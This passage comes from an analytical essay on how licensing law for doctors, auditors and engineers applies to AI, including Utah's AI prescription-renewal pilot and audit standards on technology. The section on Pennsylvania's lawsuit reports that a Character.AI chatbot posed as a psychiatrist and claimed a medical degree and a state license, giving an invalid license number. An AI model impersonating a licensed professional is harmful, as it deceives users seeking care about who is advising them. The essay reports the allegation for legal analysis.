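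FDA does not actively regulate every health app, because it has separate policies for low-risk products. General chatbots are a harder case. Their makers say people should not use them for clinical decisions, yet the public increasingly does, according to *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*. If FDA accepts those statements as proof of what the makers intend, a tool for doctors could face stricter rules than a chatbot that gives patients the same advice without a doctor. Even if FDA does not accept them, device law governs only the product, and state licensing law determines whether anyone has practiced medicine.

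## Who is practicing medicine when an AI makes the decision?

In the United States, the FDA regulates medical products and the states license the people who use them. To practice medicine, a person has to finish medical school, pass exams and train under supervision, and a state board can later discipline her or take away her license. As long as a doctor made every decision, regulators could oversee both her and the products she used.

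An AI that diagnoses or prescribes alone doesn't fit well under either FDA regulation or state medical licensing. FDA clearance doesn't authorize a product to prescribe, because that authority comes from state law. A program can't get a license, because the requirements were written for people. The company behind it usually can't get one either, because many states bar ordinary corporations from practicing medicine. A doctor can sign for the program, but then it is unclear whether the doctor or the program made the decision.

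### Can software meet the definition of medicine?

New York's Education Law defines the practice of medicine as "diagnosing, treating, operating or prescribing for any human disease", pain, injury, deformity or physical condition. The definition lists acts and, unlike Washington's definition of law practice, does not mention judgment. A program that tells a woman her joint pain is lupus and chooses a drug for her has diagnosed and prescribed in the ordinary sense of both words. The program's maker would gain little by arguing that software has no judgment, as would also be the case under Utah's definition of law practice.

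The maker has a better argument about who made the diagnosis. New York lets only a licensed or otherwise authorized "person" practice medicine. A court could follow *Reynoso* and treat the program's diagnosis as the maker's act, and the maker would answer, as OpenAI did, that it only supplied a tool. That answer must be right in some cases, because a home pregnancy test also tells its user about a physical condition, and nobody accuses its manufacturer of practicing medicine.

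A definition based on acts does not shrink as machines improve, which is an advantage over the judgment test in *Lola*. But it treats easy and hard work alike. Renewing the same blood pressure pill for the tenth year counts as prescribing, just as choosing a chemotherapy drug does. States that want to treat these differently need additional rules, and they have written some that exclude AI and some that allow it.

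### Decisions that only a human may make

California's SB 1120, enacted in 2024, applies to health insurers that use AI or other software to review whether care is medically necessary. The software may not "deny, delay, or modify" care on that ground. Only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issue, may decide whether care is medically necessary, and that person must consider the treating provider's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

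The ban covers decisions against the patient, so an insurer can apparently still let software approve a request. That makes sense, because a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong denial can leave the patient without treatment. The law's weakness is that a physician might sign the software's denials without studying them, a problem already raised in disputes over insurers' rapid denials.

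California's law reserves only a decision for humans. Illinois went further in August 2025 with its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act, which also bars licensed therapists from letting AI hold therapeutic conversations with clients. Therapists may use AI for scheduling, notes and similar support, but they may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, and they must review and approve any treatment plan it generates. Companies may not offer therapy to the public through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Violators face fines of up to $10,000.

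The act exempts peer support, religious counseling, and self-help materials not presented as therapy. A general chatbot that comforts a grieving user may therefore fall outside the act if its maker never calls it therapy. As with medical devices, much depends on how the company describes its product.

Under the federal Mammography Quality Standards Act of 1992 and the FDA's regulations, a qualified physician must interpret every mammogram. To stay qualified, the physician must read at least 960 examinations every two years. Congress was worried about poor equipment and poorly trained readers, not software, but the rule also prevents clinics from sending out results interpreted only by software. Radiologists may still use AI to help them.

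### Titles that only a human may use

Other laws restrict how a company may present its product, but not what the product may do. California already barred unlicensed people from using words that imply they hold a health care license. AB 489, enacted in 2025, extends those bans to companies that develop or deploy AI. Their advertising and their chatbots' messages may not suggest that a licensed human is providing the care or advice. Oregon's House Bill 2748, from the same year, bars any "nonhuman entity", including an AI agent, from using titles such as "registered nurse".

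Like other title rules, these are easy to apply but don't restrict who can do the work. An Oregon hospital could have a program phone patients after surgery to ask about their symptoms without breaking the title rule, as long as nobody called it a nurse. Bad advice can also do harm without a false title. According to Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, a Florida pastor alleges that dangerous advice from ChatGPT led him to delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blockage in the arteries of the lungs.

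### Pennsylvania's suit over a chatbot psychiatrist

Pennsylvania is testing whether an older licensing law already covers false claims by chatbots. On May 1, 2026, it sued Character Technologies, whose Character.AI service lets users talk with customizable characters. The alleged facts come from the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026).

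A state investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie, whose description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with Emilie about 45,500 times by mid-April. When the investigator wrote that he felt sad, empty and tired, Emilie brought up depression and offered to book an assessment. He asked whether she could assess him for medication, and she replied that this was "within my remit as a Doctor". Emilie also claimed to have a medical degree from Imperial College London and a Pennsylvania license, and gave an invalid license number.

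Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits anyone without a license from practicing medicine, purporting to practice it, using a title such as "physician" to appear authorized, or otherwise claiming to be authorized. Most of the state's specific allegations concern the false title and license number, so a court could rule for the state without deciding whether Emilie's questions about depression amounted to practicing medicine. The act also allows an injunction without proof that any individual was injured.

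It is harder to determine who made the claims. Duane Morris' *No AI Law, No Problem* describes Emilie as a user-created character. If a user wrote the description and the model generated the license number, Character.AI can say that it wrote neither. Pennsylvania argues that the company practiced medicine unlawfully by "allowing" the character to pose as a doctor. That resembles the reasoning in *Reynoso*, but the bankruptcy company had designed and advertised its own expert system, whereas Character.AI hosts millions of characters that its users invent.

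The Shapiro Administration also said it was seeking a preliminary injunction. No court had ruled on the allegations when Duane Morris wrote about the case. In October the company announced its bankruptcy, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). If someone else acquires its platform, Pennsylvania may need an order that binds the new owner.

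### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Utah has moved in the opposite direction. In 2024 its legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy that can temporarily waive rules for companies testing AI, if the agency regulating the field agrees. In October 2025 the office and the state's licensing division signed an agreement with Doctronic, which runs a health chatbot. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) described the program as the country's first state-approved one to let an AI "legally participate in medical decision-making" for prescription renewals.

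Suppose a man in rural Utah has run out of refills for lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug. He can request a renewal from Doctronic's AI program under Utah's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which all three parties signed even though it is titled a draft. He first proves his identity and photographs his pill bottle. The program compares the label with a national prescription database, then asks what the drug is for, whether it is working, what else he takes, and whether he has had side effects, allergies or changes in his health. If his answers fit clinical guidelines, it can renew the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. Otherwise it passes the case to a physician.

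The program may renew only drugs on a list of about 190. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment plan or handle controlled substances. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can send it to a physician. The patient can ask for a physician at any point.

The signed agreement reduces physician review in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, a physician reviews each one afterward. After that, physicians check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a looser second phase, with checks on only 10% of cases rather than all of them.

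### Whose prescription is it?

Under the agreement, the licensing division promises not to enforce the ban on unlicensed practice against Doctronic for these renewals, but it doesn't make the program a licensed prescriber. Colorado similarly promises not to prosecute some legal services.

The division also promises not to discipline Doctronic's doctors and other providers for acting "solely by being the named prescriber" on a renewal, in reliance on the AI and without dealing with the patient. This is nominal judgment, meaning human approval that satisfies a rule on paper although the human did not assess the matter. Utah openly allows it, though a regulator elsewhere might object. Once the early reviews end, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who knew nothing about it.

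The agreement preserves injured patients' right to sue, but Doctronic's terms of service said that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at the greater of $200 or six months of fees. In May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) proposed removing the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. The stated reason was that Doctronic, through its AI, was "as a functional matter, exercising the clinical judgment" that exposes doctors to malpractice claims. On that view, the company is in substance practicing medicine, regardless of its terms or whose name is on the prescription.

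Doctronic's proposal calls refills "repetitive administrative tasks", which supports light regulation, but it also promises an assessment that mirrors a physician's clinical decision-making, which supports trusting the result. Both descriptions are partly right. Renewing the man's lisinopril is routine if his health hasn't changed, but finding out whether it has changed takes judgment.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) made a similar point in an April letter asking the state to suspend the pilot. The board wrote that each refill requires "reassessment and clinical decision-making", and that patients who skip this may stay on outdated treatment for months or years. It had learned of the program only after it went live. Doctors, like the London nurses in the focus groups, have an interest in describing their work as judgment, but that doesn't make the description false.

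The state refused the next day. Officials replied in the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal. Headlines about renewals "without a doctor" were therefore premature. Physician review is a good defense of the first phase, but the board's objection applies mostly to the later ones.

The better answer, in the AI office's memorandum, is that ordinary refills often fall short of the board's ideal. Doctors covering for colleagues work through queues of requests with little individual review, and pharmacists in most states can provide an emergency refill from dispensing records alone. But the office concedes that these comparisons have limits. A pharmacist usually talks to the patient in person, and laboratory results and other medical history matter most in long-term treatment.

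### What the first results show

In May 2026, the state published results for the first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* reports that the program recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing physician agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the physician wanted more information, such as laboratory results. The program referred the remaining 28% of cases to a physician, who found the referral overly cautious in 31% of them. Per 1,000 requests, that would be about 65 recommended renewals that the reviewing physician did not yet accept and about 87 overly cautious referrals.

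Fierce Healthcare adds that in 97% of recommended renewals, at least one of two doctors found renewal appropriate. This measure favors the program because the second doctor reviewed only cases the first had questioned, which could raise the approval rate but never lower it. The reviewers were Doctronic's own physicians, and the sample was small. The state has since started an independent evaluation.

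Agreement is also limited as evidence because the doctors judged each case from the information the program had collected. If the man with high blood pressure forgot to mention a new kidney disease, the program and the doctor could both approve his refill, and their shared mistake would count as a success in the pilot. Finding such errors requires medical records or later health outcomes. About three months after launch, the AI office wrote on the pilot's status page, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, that it had received no reports of serious safety incidents but did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

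In its May memorandum, the office considered requiring Doctronic to obtain each patient's full medical record or provide a free telehealth visit. It recommended only that Doctronic encourage one or the other, because by one estimate 22.1% of Utah adults have no primary care provider, and a strict rule might exclude the people the pilot could help most. It also proposed removing flecainide, a heart rhythm drug, from the list and asking about signs of bleeding before each refill of certain blood thinners. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide presentation for the medical board, later listed the removal of one drug and changes to the liability terms among the pilot's improvements.

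Fierce Healthcare reported that the pilot was still in its first phase after seven months. The agreement, signed in October 2025, runs for 12 months and can be extended once, by up to another 12.

In October, Utah approved three more pilots, covering initial acne prescriptions, refills, and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (ASCO AI in Oncology, 2026). Nolla Health's acne program has three stages of physician review, according to Bruce's *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (2026). TechTarget quotes the Stanford health law professor Michelle Mello, who had warned about "scope creep" after an AI system is accepted. Her main concern was that vendors would change a tool without new scrutiny, but the state's own policy has widened too. Doctronic's agreement ruled out new prescriptions, and within a year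 Utah allowed another company's AI to issue them.

### A federal bill to let AI prescribe

Utah can waive its own rules but not federal ones. Federal drug law requires a prescription from a practitioner "licensed by law" to administer the drug, and the agreement leaves Doctronic subject to federal law. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signaled it doesn't plan to intervene. The pilot therefore depends partly on federal officials continuing not to intervene.

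The Healthy Technology Act would remove that uncertainty. Representative David Schweikert introduced the current version, H.R. 238, in January 2025. An AI would count as a practitioner who can prescribe drugs if a state statute authorized it to do so and the FDA had approved, cleared or authorized the technology. The bill would thus require decisions from both the state, which regulates practitioners, and the FDA, which regulates products. Utah's pilot might not meet the first condition, because the state acted through a temporary waiver, not a statute authorizing AI to prescribe.

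The bill wouldn't require any state to accept AI prescribers, and it doesn't address who would be responsible for a bad prescription. A board can suspend a doctor who prescribes carelessly, but suspending a program would cut off all its patients, including those it was treating well. The House referred the bill to its Energy and Commerce Committee. It had not become law by July 2026, when the Associated Press described federal law as still barring AI from handling prescriptions. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

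### What human-only rules protect and cost

A doctor can notice things the patient didn't type, such as slurred speech or a swollen leg. She can also lose her license. Her mistakes mostly affect her own patients, whereas a flaw in a widely used program can affect everyone who gives it similar answers. A company can correct such a flaw for everyone at once, but only after somebody finds it. These are good reasons to require a human doctor, provided she actually reviews the case.

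The main drawback is that some people go without care. Utah's AI office cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to patients not taking their medication as prescribed. Only part of that number should be weighed against the risks of AI refills. Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting prescriptions, and he included patients who can't afford their drugs, whom a faster refill won't help. The benefit could still be large for someone who would otherwise run out of a needed drug while waiting weeks for an appointment.

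Breast screening offers much stronger evidence about AI than the Utah pilot does. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial of about 106,000 Swedish women. In the comparison group, two radiologists read each mammogram, as is standard in Sweden. In the other group, software scored each mammogram for risk. One radiologist then read those with lower scores and two read those with the highest, aided by the software's marks.

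Radiologists using AI detected 80.5% of cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for pairs of radiologists without it, without raising more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, though the difference was not statistically significant. Interim results had shown a 44% cut in reading workload, according to a January 2026 report by the cancer news service ecancer. For every 100 women, that would mean about 112 readings instead of 200.

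The trial tested radiologists using AI, so it does not show that reading mammograms without a radiologist is safe. The software may have missed cancers that the radiologists caught. Because a physician read every mammogram, the trial does show that AI can bring large gains even under a rule that requires a human. The American rule allows the same arrangement, although the savings would be smaller where only one radiologist reads each mammogram now.

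The American rule would block the next step, in which software alone clears the women at lowest risk. Researchers can estimate the danger by running the software on old mammograms and counting the cancers it would have missed. But that can't show how clinics would behave without a radiologist reading the mammograms, and the rule also obstructs an American trial that could show this. Utah's agreement allows such evidence to be collected gradually, because doctors check every decision at first and only samples later. A similar test for mammograms would require Congress to change the law, because no state can waive it.

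## What is left of the auditor's judgment when software does the testing?

American law requires a licensed accountant to issue the audit opinion, but unlicensed staff or software can do most of the work that leads up to it. The law is stricter about mammograms, since a physician must interpret every one.

An audit opinion is an independent accountant's conclusion on whether a company's financial statements fairly present its finances, in all material respects, under the accounting rules. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates audits of American public companies, says in its *General Responsibilities of the Auditor in Conducting an Audit* (2024) that this conclusion provides "a high level of assurance", but not absolute assurance. Investors and lenders rely on the opinion because they can't check the company's books themselves.

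### A license for the signature

Many state laws follow the Uniform Accountancy Act, a model law from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants and the association of state licensing boards. The act allows only license holders to issue a report on financial statements. It defines a "report" as wording that states or implies that the statements are reliable, from someone who claims special competence in accounting or auditing. Firms that audit public companies must also register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. American firms sign the opinion in the firm's name, while in Britain a named individual signs on the firm's behalf.

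The law reserves the signed opinion for licensed firms, so a licensed firm would still have to issue it even if software did every test in the audit. The sweeping reading of *Lola* has no counterpart here, because matching invoices to delivery notes never required a license and still doesn't when a program does it. A software company that sold its own certificates of reliability and claimed auditing expertise would probably be issuing reports without a license.

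But a rule about who may sign doesn't settle how much of the work the signer must think through. Auditing standards address this by requiring auditors to exercise judgment.

### What the standards mean by judgment

Many countries adopt the standards of the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB). Its basic standard, ISA 200, defines professional judgment as applying relevant training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions about what to do in a particular audit, within the auditing, accounting and ethical standards. It defines professional skepticism as an attitude that includes a questioning mind, alertness to signs of error or fraud, and a critical assessment of the evidence.

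The American standard, AS 1000, has nearly the same definitions. It defines judgment as using training, knowledge and experience to make informed decisions and reach well-reasoned conclusions. Skepticism is a questioning mind and a critical assessment of the information. AS 1000 replaced four older standards for fiscal years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. The PCAOB notes that under one of them, auditors were not to accept weak evidence just because they believed the managers were honest.

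The auditing standards require the auditor to exercise judgment and skepticism, so they make clear whose judgment counts, unlike the definitions of law practice in Washington and Nebraska. A program that reasons well doesn't fulfill that duty for her. But the standards' definitions don't specify which decisions she must work out herself, and software can now contribute to nearly all of them.

### Judgment at each step of an audit

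Suppose a firm is auditing a wholesaler of garden tools with $60 million in annual sales and $4 million in profit before tax.

Auditors begin by assessing where the financial statements are most likely to be wrong. If the sales director's bonus depends on annual sales, for example, she has a reason to record January's sales in December. Software can already help find such risks. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* (2026), a study of public reports by Britain's four largest audit firms, notes that EY uses AI in risk assessment worldwide and that KPMG had used software to score transactions in nearly 900 British audits. A score can direct auditors to a sale, but they have to decide whether the bonus makes the risk serious.

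Auditors also set materiality, the size of error that could change the decisions of someone relying on the statements. They often start from about 5% of profit before tax, which here is $200,000. A spreadsheet can do that calculation, but auditors need judgment to decide whether profit is the right starting point and whether a smaller error would matter because it hides a breach of the company's loan terms.

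Auditors then gather evidence. Firms are developing AI tools to spot anomalies, test transactions in detail, and check that figures in the financial statements agree with the underlying records, according to the IAASB's *Technology Quality Management Roundtables* (2026). The auditors must decide whether the results are relevant, reliable and sufficient.

Estimates usually take more judgment because nobody can look up the right answer. Suppose the wholesaler expects that customers will never pay $600,000 of what they owe, while a program trained on past payments predicts $900,000. The $300,000 difference is larger than materiality, and managers explain it by saying that their biggest late payer has just found new investors. The international standard on estimates requires auditors to consider uncertainty and management bias, so they have to decide whether the explanation is believable or just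 convenient for the managers.

Finally, the auditors decide what opinion to give. If they conclude that the $600,000 estimate is too low and the company refuses to change it, they may have to qualify the opinion, which means publicly stating an exception to it. A program can draft the wording, but the firm must decide whether the evidence justifies a step that could alarm the company's lenders and lose the firm a client.

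### Testing 50,000 sales instead of 60

The wholesaler's $60 million comes from 50,000 sales. Suppose 120 of them, each for $4,000, appear in the accounts for the last three days of December although the goods left the warehouse in January. Together they overstate the year's sales by $480,000, more than twice the materiality threshold.

A traditional team might check 60 sales chosen at random. Each pick has a 99.76% chance of missing the 120 bad ones, so the chance that all 60 miss them is 0.9976^60, or about 87%. Real auditors do better because they also choose items by risk, and many would look at late-December sales separately. They use judgment to decide which sales to check and how many.

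Now suppose a program compares all 50,000 sales with the orders, delivery records and payments. It flags 1,200 that don't match. In 700 cases the customer paid in installments, in 380 the goods arrived in several deliveries, and in the other 120 there is no delivery record from before the end of the year. The auditors no longer have to choose a sample of sales, but they still have to decide which flags matter. At 15 minutes each, checking every flag would take 300 hours, compared with 15 hours for the original sample. They will probably check a few of the 700 installment sales and accept the rest, so they will still be sampling, only at a later stage.

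Choosing the settings also requires judgment. If the team sets the program to ignore missing delivery records for sales under $5,000, because small sales seem unimportant, all 120 bad sales disappear from the list. Each is far below the materiality threshold, and only their total is a problem.

The 48,800 sales that matched are weaker evidence than they may seem. The program compared the company's records with each other, so an invented sale with an invented order, delivery note and payment record would pass. An auditor who tests 60 sales has time to contact the customers. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026), from Britain's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), similarly says that AI can produce results for a whole population, but its evidence about each item may be less conclusive than evidence from traditional testing.

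Explanatory material in ISA 200 still lets auditors accept documents as genuine unless they have reason to believe otherwise. In January 2026, the Public Interest Oversight Board, which oversees the IAASB, said this sentence had raised concerns about how skeptical auditors must be. It added that auditors' failures involving falsified documents had played a part in some major recent scandals (reproduced in a meeting pack from New Zealand's standards board, NZAuASB 2026). The sentence matters more when a program's match is the only check most sales receive.

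### What standard setters require and what they advise

American auditors of public companies have new binding rules on technology-assisted analysis, which apply in full to audits of calendar year 2026. According to a guide from CalCPA, California's society of accountants, AS 1105 requires auditors to evaluate whether information they obtain or process with technological tools is relevant and reliable. Under AS 2301, they must investigate the items their analysis identifies and determine whether these point to misstatements or weak controls, "individually or in the aggregate". The wholesaler's auditors therefore can't dismiss the 120 sales just because each one is small. The amendments don't deal with AI specifically or with how firms should govern their AI tools.

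The PCAOB has been asking whether to do more. On June 23, 2026, it requested comments on its plans for future standards (PCAOB, 2026). In the request, the board described data and technology, including AI, as a "critical emerging issue" (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB seeks public input on standard-setting priorities for the first time*). The request imposed no duties. The board updated its agendas around the start of October (CPA Practice Advisor, 2026), and its *Standard-Setting, Research, Rulemaking, and Related Activities* lists data and technology as a research project. Such research can lead to a new standard, staff guidance or just more research.

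For audits of private American companies, the AICPA's existing standards apply to AI as they do to any other method. CalCPA explains that an AI's list of exceptions is not sufficient evidence by itself, and that the note "AI tool was used" doesn't meet the documentation standard.

The IAASB held eight roundtables in the second half of 2025 with 243 participants, including auditors, regulators, investors and academics. Participants expected AI to eventually coordinate audits from start to finish, but regarded human oversight as "non-negotiable". They found the existing quality standards sound and wanted help applying them. In response, the IAASB chose to write non-authoritative guidance, which it can publish and update faster than a standard.

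According to the IAASB's *Technology and the Future of Audit and Assurance*, the first of four guides is now available. The guide explains what counts as an AI-enabled tool and how firms can assess the risks, but adds no requirements. The guide on how audit teams should use and oversee these tools, which bears most directly on the individual auditor's judgment, is due in April or May 2027. The IAASB has also proposed revisions to three binding standards, including the one on audit evidence. These proposals don't bind auditors yet and are open for comment until December 15, 2026, according to the IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026).

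In March 2026, Britain's FRC published guidance on generative and agentic AI that it called the first from any audit regulator (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The law firm DAC Beachcroft points out that the guidance creates no new auditing standards. Binding British standards already require firms to manage audit quality and document their work. The FRC advises firms on how to do both when a tool's output may be wrong, when staff may misuse a correct output, or when the firm's method may fall short of the standards. As an example of misuse, it describes a tool that searches contracts for leases and summarizes what it finds. An auditor might mistake the summary for one of the whole contract and miss other obligations.

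The FRC allows firms to review a tool's output less closely if the tool performs well in testing and staff know how to use it. Firms may also accept a higher risk of faulty output from a tool if using it still lowers the overall risk of a wrong opinion. Deciding how much review is enough also takes professional judgment. Some of the human judgment therefore moves from individual audits to the central team that tests and approves the tool, much as a North Carolina lawyer reviews legal software before customers use it. This seems sensible for matching invoices, but it is riskier for the unpaid debts, because testing on other companies can't reveal whether this customer's new investors exist.

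### What firms disclose and how auditors treat AI evidence

The study of Britain's four largest audit firms scored each firm's 2024 transparency report from 0 to 2 on seven topics, including human oversight, testing and documentation. All four firms got full marks for stating that auditors remain responsible. They disclosed less about how they test their AI tools, and only PwC explicitly required clear documentation when auditors use generative AI. None of the reports disclosed error rates or how often auditors override a tool.

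| Firm | AI disclosure score | Inspected audits rated good or needing only limited improvements |
|---|---|---|
| PwC | 100 | 76% |
| Deloitte | 85.7 | 94% |
| EY | 85.7 | 76% |
| KPMG | 71.4 | 89% |

The FRC's inspection results don't follow the disclosure scores. PwC disclosed the most but tied for the lowest inspection result. The table covers only four firms, one person scored the reports, and inspectors chose audits by risk, so it can't show whether disclosure helps or hurts. But it suggests that a firm's public promises about human judgment are a poor guide to the quality of its audits.

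Experiments on trust in algorithms give mixed results. *Professional Judgment and AI Governance in Audit and Sustainability Assurance* cites a 2015 study by Dietvorst and colleagues in which people avoided an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, and a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues in which people preferred an algorithm's advice. Neither study was specifically about auditing.

Commerford and colleagues (2022) tested auditors on complex estimates and found that they proposed smaller corrections to management's figure when the contradicting evidence came from their firm's AI system than when it came from a human specialist. Distrusting the AI favored the managers in this case, though it may sound like healthy skepticism. At the wholesaler, an auditor who discounts the program's $900,000 prediction makes it easier for the company to keep its $600,000 estimate.

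In a 2024 experiment, Commerford and colleagues found that auditors could rely more on AI when they could give it input. Greater reliance helps only if the AI is reliable. Auditors can rely on AI too much or too little, so a rule that only warns against automation bias could worsen the under-reliance seen in the 2022 experiment.

### Why keep judgment as a duty?

*PCAOB's Logothetis* (Hood, 2026) reports that the PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, thinks AI can do only part of an auditor's job. That may not stay true, but the case for the auditor's duty doesn't depend on it. In his PCAOB speech *In the Arena*, board member George Botic gives a more durable reason, which is that AI "cannot assume responsibility for the audit opinion". Companies pay their own auditors, and managers often want flattering numbers. The duty gives auditors something to lose if they go along. A program has no license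 to lose, and its maker may have no duty to the investors who rely on the opinion.

The duty also lets firms automate more of the testing as software improves, without lawmakers having to redefine an audit. Under the FRC's approach, firms can reduce human review as evidence accumulates that a tool works. The exemption for medical software does not loosen in this way as programs become more accurate.

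The main objection is that nobody can inspect the auditor's judgment if the reasoning took place in a model. Inspectors arrive after the audit and read the working papers. Suppose a model studies the wholesaler's unpaid bills, concludes that $600,000 is reasonable, and writes a two-page memo that the auditor approves. An inspector would find a well-argued memo whether the auditor spent a day challenging it or a minute skimming it. Such a memo used to be decent evidence that somebody had thought about the matter. The reasons in the memo also may not be what led the model to its conclusion, as with a model's explanation of a diagnosis.

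Inspectors cannot observe an auditor's reasoning directly, and a program is in some ways easier to examine. They can run it again on the same data or plant false sales to see whether it finds them. According to CalCPA, PCAOB inspectors have already criticized firms that used AI to look for unusual accounting entries without documenting how they had calibrated it, what data it used, or how they evaluated false alarms. Missing documentation is a deficiency even if the AI was right. CalCPA also reports that a PCAOB board member warned that inspectors could demand so much documentation that AI becomes costlier to defend than manual sampling.

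Records like these can show that a firm had good grounds to trust its tool, but not that the auditor exercised judgment on this audit. The objection is therefore strong for estimates, where the conclusion depends on how someone weighed uncertain facts, but weak for matching invoices, where anyone can repeat the check. Firms could better document that judgment by recording what evidence the auditor sought beyond the model's memo, where she disagreed, and why. For the wholesaler, a note of her call to the late-paying customer's new investors would be better evidence of judgment than her approval of the memo.

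Even good records won't help if auditors lose the ability to disagree with the software. The FRC mentions the erosion of human expertise as a risk to firms but leaves it outside the scope of its guidance. Junior auditors have traditionally learned what a suspicious sale looks like by checking hundreds of ordinary ones. If software does that work from their first day, firms will have to find another way to teach them this before they are senior enough to sign audit reports.

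## What does an engineer's seal certify when AI produced the design?

An audit firm can sign its opinion after software has done most of the testing, but an engineer who signs a design often also has to follow rules about how she takes part in the work before she signs.

Each American state licenses its own engineers, but many states borrow wording from a Model Law written by the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), whose members are 69 licensing boards. The Model Law has no legal force until a state adopts it.

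### Work that "requires" an education

NCEES's *Motions to Be Presented at the 2026 Annual Meeting* (2026) reproduces the Model Law's definition of engineering practice. The definition covers any service or creative work "requiring engineering education, training, and experience" in applying engineering principles and interpreting engineering data. It includes designing buildings, machines and other systems that could affect public health, safety and welfare.

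If a program with no degree and no experience on a building site can design a safe bridge, someone could argue that designing bridges no longer requires education, training or experience. That argument takes "requiring" to mean what is needed to get the work done by any means. The definition would then shrink each time software became able to do another task, as under the sweeping reading of *Lola*. But "requiring" can also mean what a person would need to do the work competently, and on that reading designing a bridge stays within the definition even when software does it.

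The second reading is more natural. For decades, engineers have used software to calculate the forces in buildings, and nobody concluded that the calculations had stopped being engineering. But an engineer normally ran that software, so this history is weak evidence about a design that no engineer touched. New York's chatbot bill avoids the problem because its test is what the law would be if a human had given the same advice. The Model Law has no such wording.

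The ambiguity probably does less damage in engineering than in law. Building officials commonly require an engineer's seal on the plans before they permit a large structure, so a developer with an excellent AI design for a tower would still have to find a licensed engineer. The bakery owner can act on a chatbot's advice about her lease without any official's approval.

### What the seal means

A seal is a stamp or electronic mark bearing the engineer's name and license number. The rules tie it to how the engineer worked rather than making it a promise that the structure is safe. In North Carolina, for example, an engineer may seal a document only if she was in responsible charge of the work.

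The National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) takes direct control and personal supervision to mean an active part in the work from conception to completion. The engineer must make the engineering decisions or have authority over the people who make them. NSPE says that an engineer who reviews drawings after someone else has prepared them, with no involvement in the design, has not been in responsible charge.

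The engineer, like the auditor, therefore has a duty to exercise judgment, but the timing of her involvement also matters. If she arrives too late, she may be unable to seal even a perfect design, though she might be able to seal a mediocre one that she worked on throughout.

Much engineering needs no seal. Many states let engineers work without a license if they design products for the manufacturer that employs them. This industrial exemption depends on who employs the engineer, not on how much judgment she uses, so a manufacturer that lets AI design its gearboxes gains no new freedom from licensing law.

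### What engineering boards have said about AI

NCEES adopted Position Statement 6.10 on AI in 2025. It holds engineers ultimately responsible for decisions and bars them from using AI to work outside their competence. They must check AI output independently before relying on it, and the results should be verifiable, with clear records of methods, data and assumptions. The statement describes AI as a tool "to assist, not replace, professional judgment" and calls for engineers to oversee and validate "all critical processes". It doesn't specify which processes are critical or whether an engineer may wait until the design is finished to begin oversight.

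The NCEES statement is advice, and NCEES encourages its member boards to write their own guidelines or rules. Some have simply passed the statement on. In January 2026, the Idaho Board of Professional Engineers and Professional Land Surveyors sent it to license holders in a letter, *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying*. The board wrote that AI tools were producing more plans and technical analyses nationwide and that Idaho had not adopted the statement into law or rule.

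North Carolina's board had already gone into more detail in its *Guidelines on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Engineering and Surveying Services* (2025), which build on the state's binding rule about seals. Under the guidelines, engineers should supervise both the work in progress and the final product, with authority to change or reject either. They should give an AI only data they have verified, and keep records of its inputs and outputs. They must also be "capable of reproducing the output independently from any AI program".

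The guidelines often use the word "shall", but their legal force comes from the rules they cite. An engineer who ignored the guidelines would still take a risk, because the board that wrote them also enforces those rules.

The demand for reproducibility could be mild or severe, depending on what "output" means. Suppose a program compares 40,000 ways to arrange the columns in a hospital and picks the one that uses the least steel. An engineer can calculate whether that arrangement is strong enough, but she can't repeat the search by hand and might never have thought of the arrangement herself. If "output" means the finding that the structure is strong enough, she can comply. If it means the arrangement, engineers could use AI only for designs they would have reached without it. The first meaning makes more sense, because the people in the hospital need the building to stand up whether or not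 an engineer could have found the layout alone.

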